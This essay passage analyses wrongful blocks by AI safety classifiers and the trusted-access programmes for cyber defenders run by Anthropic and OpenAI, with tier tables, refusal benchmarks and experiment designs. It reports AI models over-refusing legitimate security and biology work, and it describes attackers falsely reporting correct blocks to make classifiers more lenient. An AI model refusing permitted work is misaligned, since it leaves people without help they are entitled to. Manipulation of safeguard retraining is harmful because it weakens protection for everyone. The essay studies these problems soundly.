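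Developers can also retrain a classifier on its known mistakes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* asks users to report wrongful blocks and says that the reports help the company narrow its safeguards. It doesn't say how many reports arrive or how much they help. The August update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% also drew on expert advice and rewritten rules, so users' reports can't be the only cause of the drop.

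User reports overrepresent mistaken blocks, because people who get harmful requests through have no reason to report them. Retraining on reports alone would make a classifier steadily more lenient. Attackers could speed this up by reporting correct blocks as mistakes, so developers have to check the reports before retraining, then test the new classifier on requests known to be harmful. Reports also miss users who left without complaining.

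GPT-6 Astra apparently reduced both errors at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, but gives no figures for either change.

### Judging the user as well as the request

A request for help with malware is less worrying from an account with years of ordinary security work than from one that somebody opened an hour ago. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards, but doesn't list them. Any such signal, or a formal identity check, divides users into groups with different odds of misuse:

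$$\text{odds in the group} = \text{odds overall} \times \frac{\text{share of misusers in the group}}{\text{share of honest users in the group}}$$

An identity check that works makes the people who don't take it look more suspicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of honest security researchers pass a check, along with 5% of misusers. Among those who pass, the odds of misuse fall to a tenth of what they were. Among everyone else they rise by a factor of 1.9, because that group still includes most of the misusers but only half of the honest researchers. An honest researcher who won't upload her passport could then face stricter safeguards than before the check existed.

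Signals based on past behavior also do little for newcomers, who have no record yet. On Wikipedia, at least, newcomers were the most likely to leave after a rejection. These signals can compound an earlier mistake, because if OpenAI has wrongly flagged someone as potentially high risk, GPT-6 Astra may then refuse that person more often.

### Who gets trusted access?

By August, many people who defend computer systems were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now both have trusted access schemes for these defenders. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 and has since become Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier that adds authorised attacks. The table combines the current rules from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

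| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None set |
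| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, incident response, malware analysis | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | None given |

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research. A biologist therefore needs her employer to join the program. Approval for security work doesn't help her, because it leaves the biology safeguards unchanged.

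Neither company gives a count of admissions on these pages. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI said it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but those figures are a goal.

How much a user gains depends heavily on their access tier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the replies to a request for code demonstrating a published software flaw. The standard model either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and instructions for using it. When the user then asked for a test against a live website, the model with trusted access declined, and only the specialised model went ahead.

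The lower tier barely helps with more advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests each model completed in a test that covered exploit chains and ways to bypass login systems.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
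| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the classifiers around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. The test is weak evidence about the ordinary defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, where the gain could be much larger. But the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, now keep their standard safeguards even with Blue. An individual can join Anthropic's Defense tier and use Claude Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards.

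Security teams have to apply for the Defense tier before they need it, because even a two-day wait is too long during an attack. The tier covers incident response, so it would have suited Hugging Face's staff well, but the intruders spread through the company's systems over a weekend. A firm that handles break-ins for clients also needs a separate approval for each service, with a target turnaround of about a week.

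### When the identity check makes the mistake

A check meant to reduce false accusations can produce new ones. In August OpenAI removed some people's Blue access because of what it called its own technical error and asked them to verify again. One user in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had been approved for more than a month. When he reapplied, OpenAI told him that his identity couldn't be verified or his account was ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't restore his earlier approval.

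At that time OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. It now lets people try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but its support staff still can't override or explain a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company writes that Anthropic's programme admitted him instantly, while OpenAI's rejected him even though its identity check had succeeded. Another customer, in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, complains that such checks treat loyal customers like suspects. Forum posts can't show how common these failures are, but OpenAI has confirmed that its August error affected more than one account. Being rejected after handing over a passport is probably more insulting than an ordinary refusal, because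 the company has judged the person and not just a prompt.

### Objections to trusted access

Critics can object that these schemes favour established institutions. To join Anthropic's Red Team tier, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, a credit for a recently discovered flaw or something similar. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A talented researcher working alone can't join. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a small group full access to Astra's hacking abilities but declined to name the organisations in it, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the choice was fair.

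OpenAI replies that it wants clear criteria and automated checks so that it doesn't have to pick who may defend themselves. It also says that buying its products doesn't guarantee admission. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The money should help a hospital that can't afford the tools, but it doesn't help a researcher who lacks the right employer or lives where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak.

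Joining also means giving up some privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which is a serious drawback for an incident responder whose logs contain stolen passwords. Anthropic exempts organisations that already have an arrangement against retention, and plans to let other organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Individuals have neither option, so they have to give up more privacy than a large company and get less access.

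The schemes can also admit the wrong people. Checking a passport doesn't reveal what its holder intends, and a government could set up a real security firm to get access. Both companies therefore keep some limits on all users. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and in the higher tiers it also caps the number of users and requires background checks. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, which stops a thief who has only their password.

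These measures protect well against stolen accounts and less well against a dishonest member. A well-funded hacking group may already have another capable model, so admitting the group by mistake adds fairly little harm. Admitting someone who wants to build a biological weapon could be disastrous, which is a good reason to be slower and stricter about biology.

### What should a developer record?

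To tell whether any of these measures works, a developer needs to know how much harm its false positives do. Most of that information passes through its systems. The table lists the data it could keep for each flag and the mistake that would most easily invalidate the result.

| What to record | What it reveals | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Retries over the next few days | Whether users explain, disguise or drop the request | Looking only in the same conversation |
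| Cancellations and amount of use over several months | Lost customers and lost work | Counting only cancellations, when people may move part of their work |
| Reversed decisions, and a review of random flags that nobody contested | The number of wrongful flags | Treating the reversal rate as the error rate |
| The classifier's score, version and threshold | Which users were just above or below the line | Comparing scores from different versions |

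Reviewers should also note why a harmless request was blocked. If the classifier made a mistake, better training may help. If the request fell within the safety margin, the developer has to decide whether the added safety justifies blocking harmless requests. The developer should count the people it flags as well as the requests.

Compiling these records itself intrudes on users' privacy, because reviewers have to read private conversations, many of them innocent. A random sample of a few thousand conversations would usually be enough to estimate an error rate, and the developer could delete the text of each one after recording the verdict.

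### Experiments that don't release anything dangerous

Records show what flagged users did, but not what they would have done if the safeguard had treated them differently. A developer can test that without answering dangerous requests by running a randomized experiment that keeps every block in place and varies what users are told or offered. In May, OpenAI's notice told blocked users to try rephrasing and to apply for trusted access. OpenAI could show each suggestion to a random half of them, then compare how many came back, applied, or began disguising their requests. Anthropic could similarly test whether people prefer an automatic fallback or a choice between the weaker model and editing the message.

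The developer should assign people rather than single requests, because someone who sees both versions can't tell it anything about either. It also needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in cancellations from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If 10% of flagged users normally cancel within three months, an experiment needs about 15,000 people in each group to detect a rise to 11%. A large service can do this if the experiment includes only people whom the safeguard has flagged. If it included everyone and only one user in 100 was ever flagged, the difference between the groups would be 100 times smaller, and the experiment would need about 10,000 times as many people.

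Developers can also use waiting lists to run experiments. High demand has delayed Anthropic's Red Team reviews, so some qualified applicants already have to wait. If Anthropic reviewed equally strong applications in random order, it could compare the people admitted early with those still waiting and learn whether trusted access keeps customers or reduces their use of other tools.

Sometimes a developer will want to test what happens when it lets more requests through. If it released 10,000 flagged requests that each had a 0.25% chance of being harmful, it should expect to help about 25 misusers. It could accept that if the requests were about a software flaw that every security scanner already finds, since those misusers would gain almost nothing. It shouldn't run the experiment on questions about growing a pathogen, and would have to rely on expert reviewers to find the harmless requests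 among the blocked ones.
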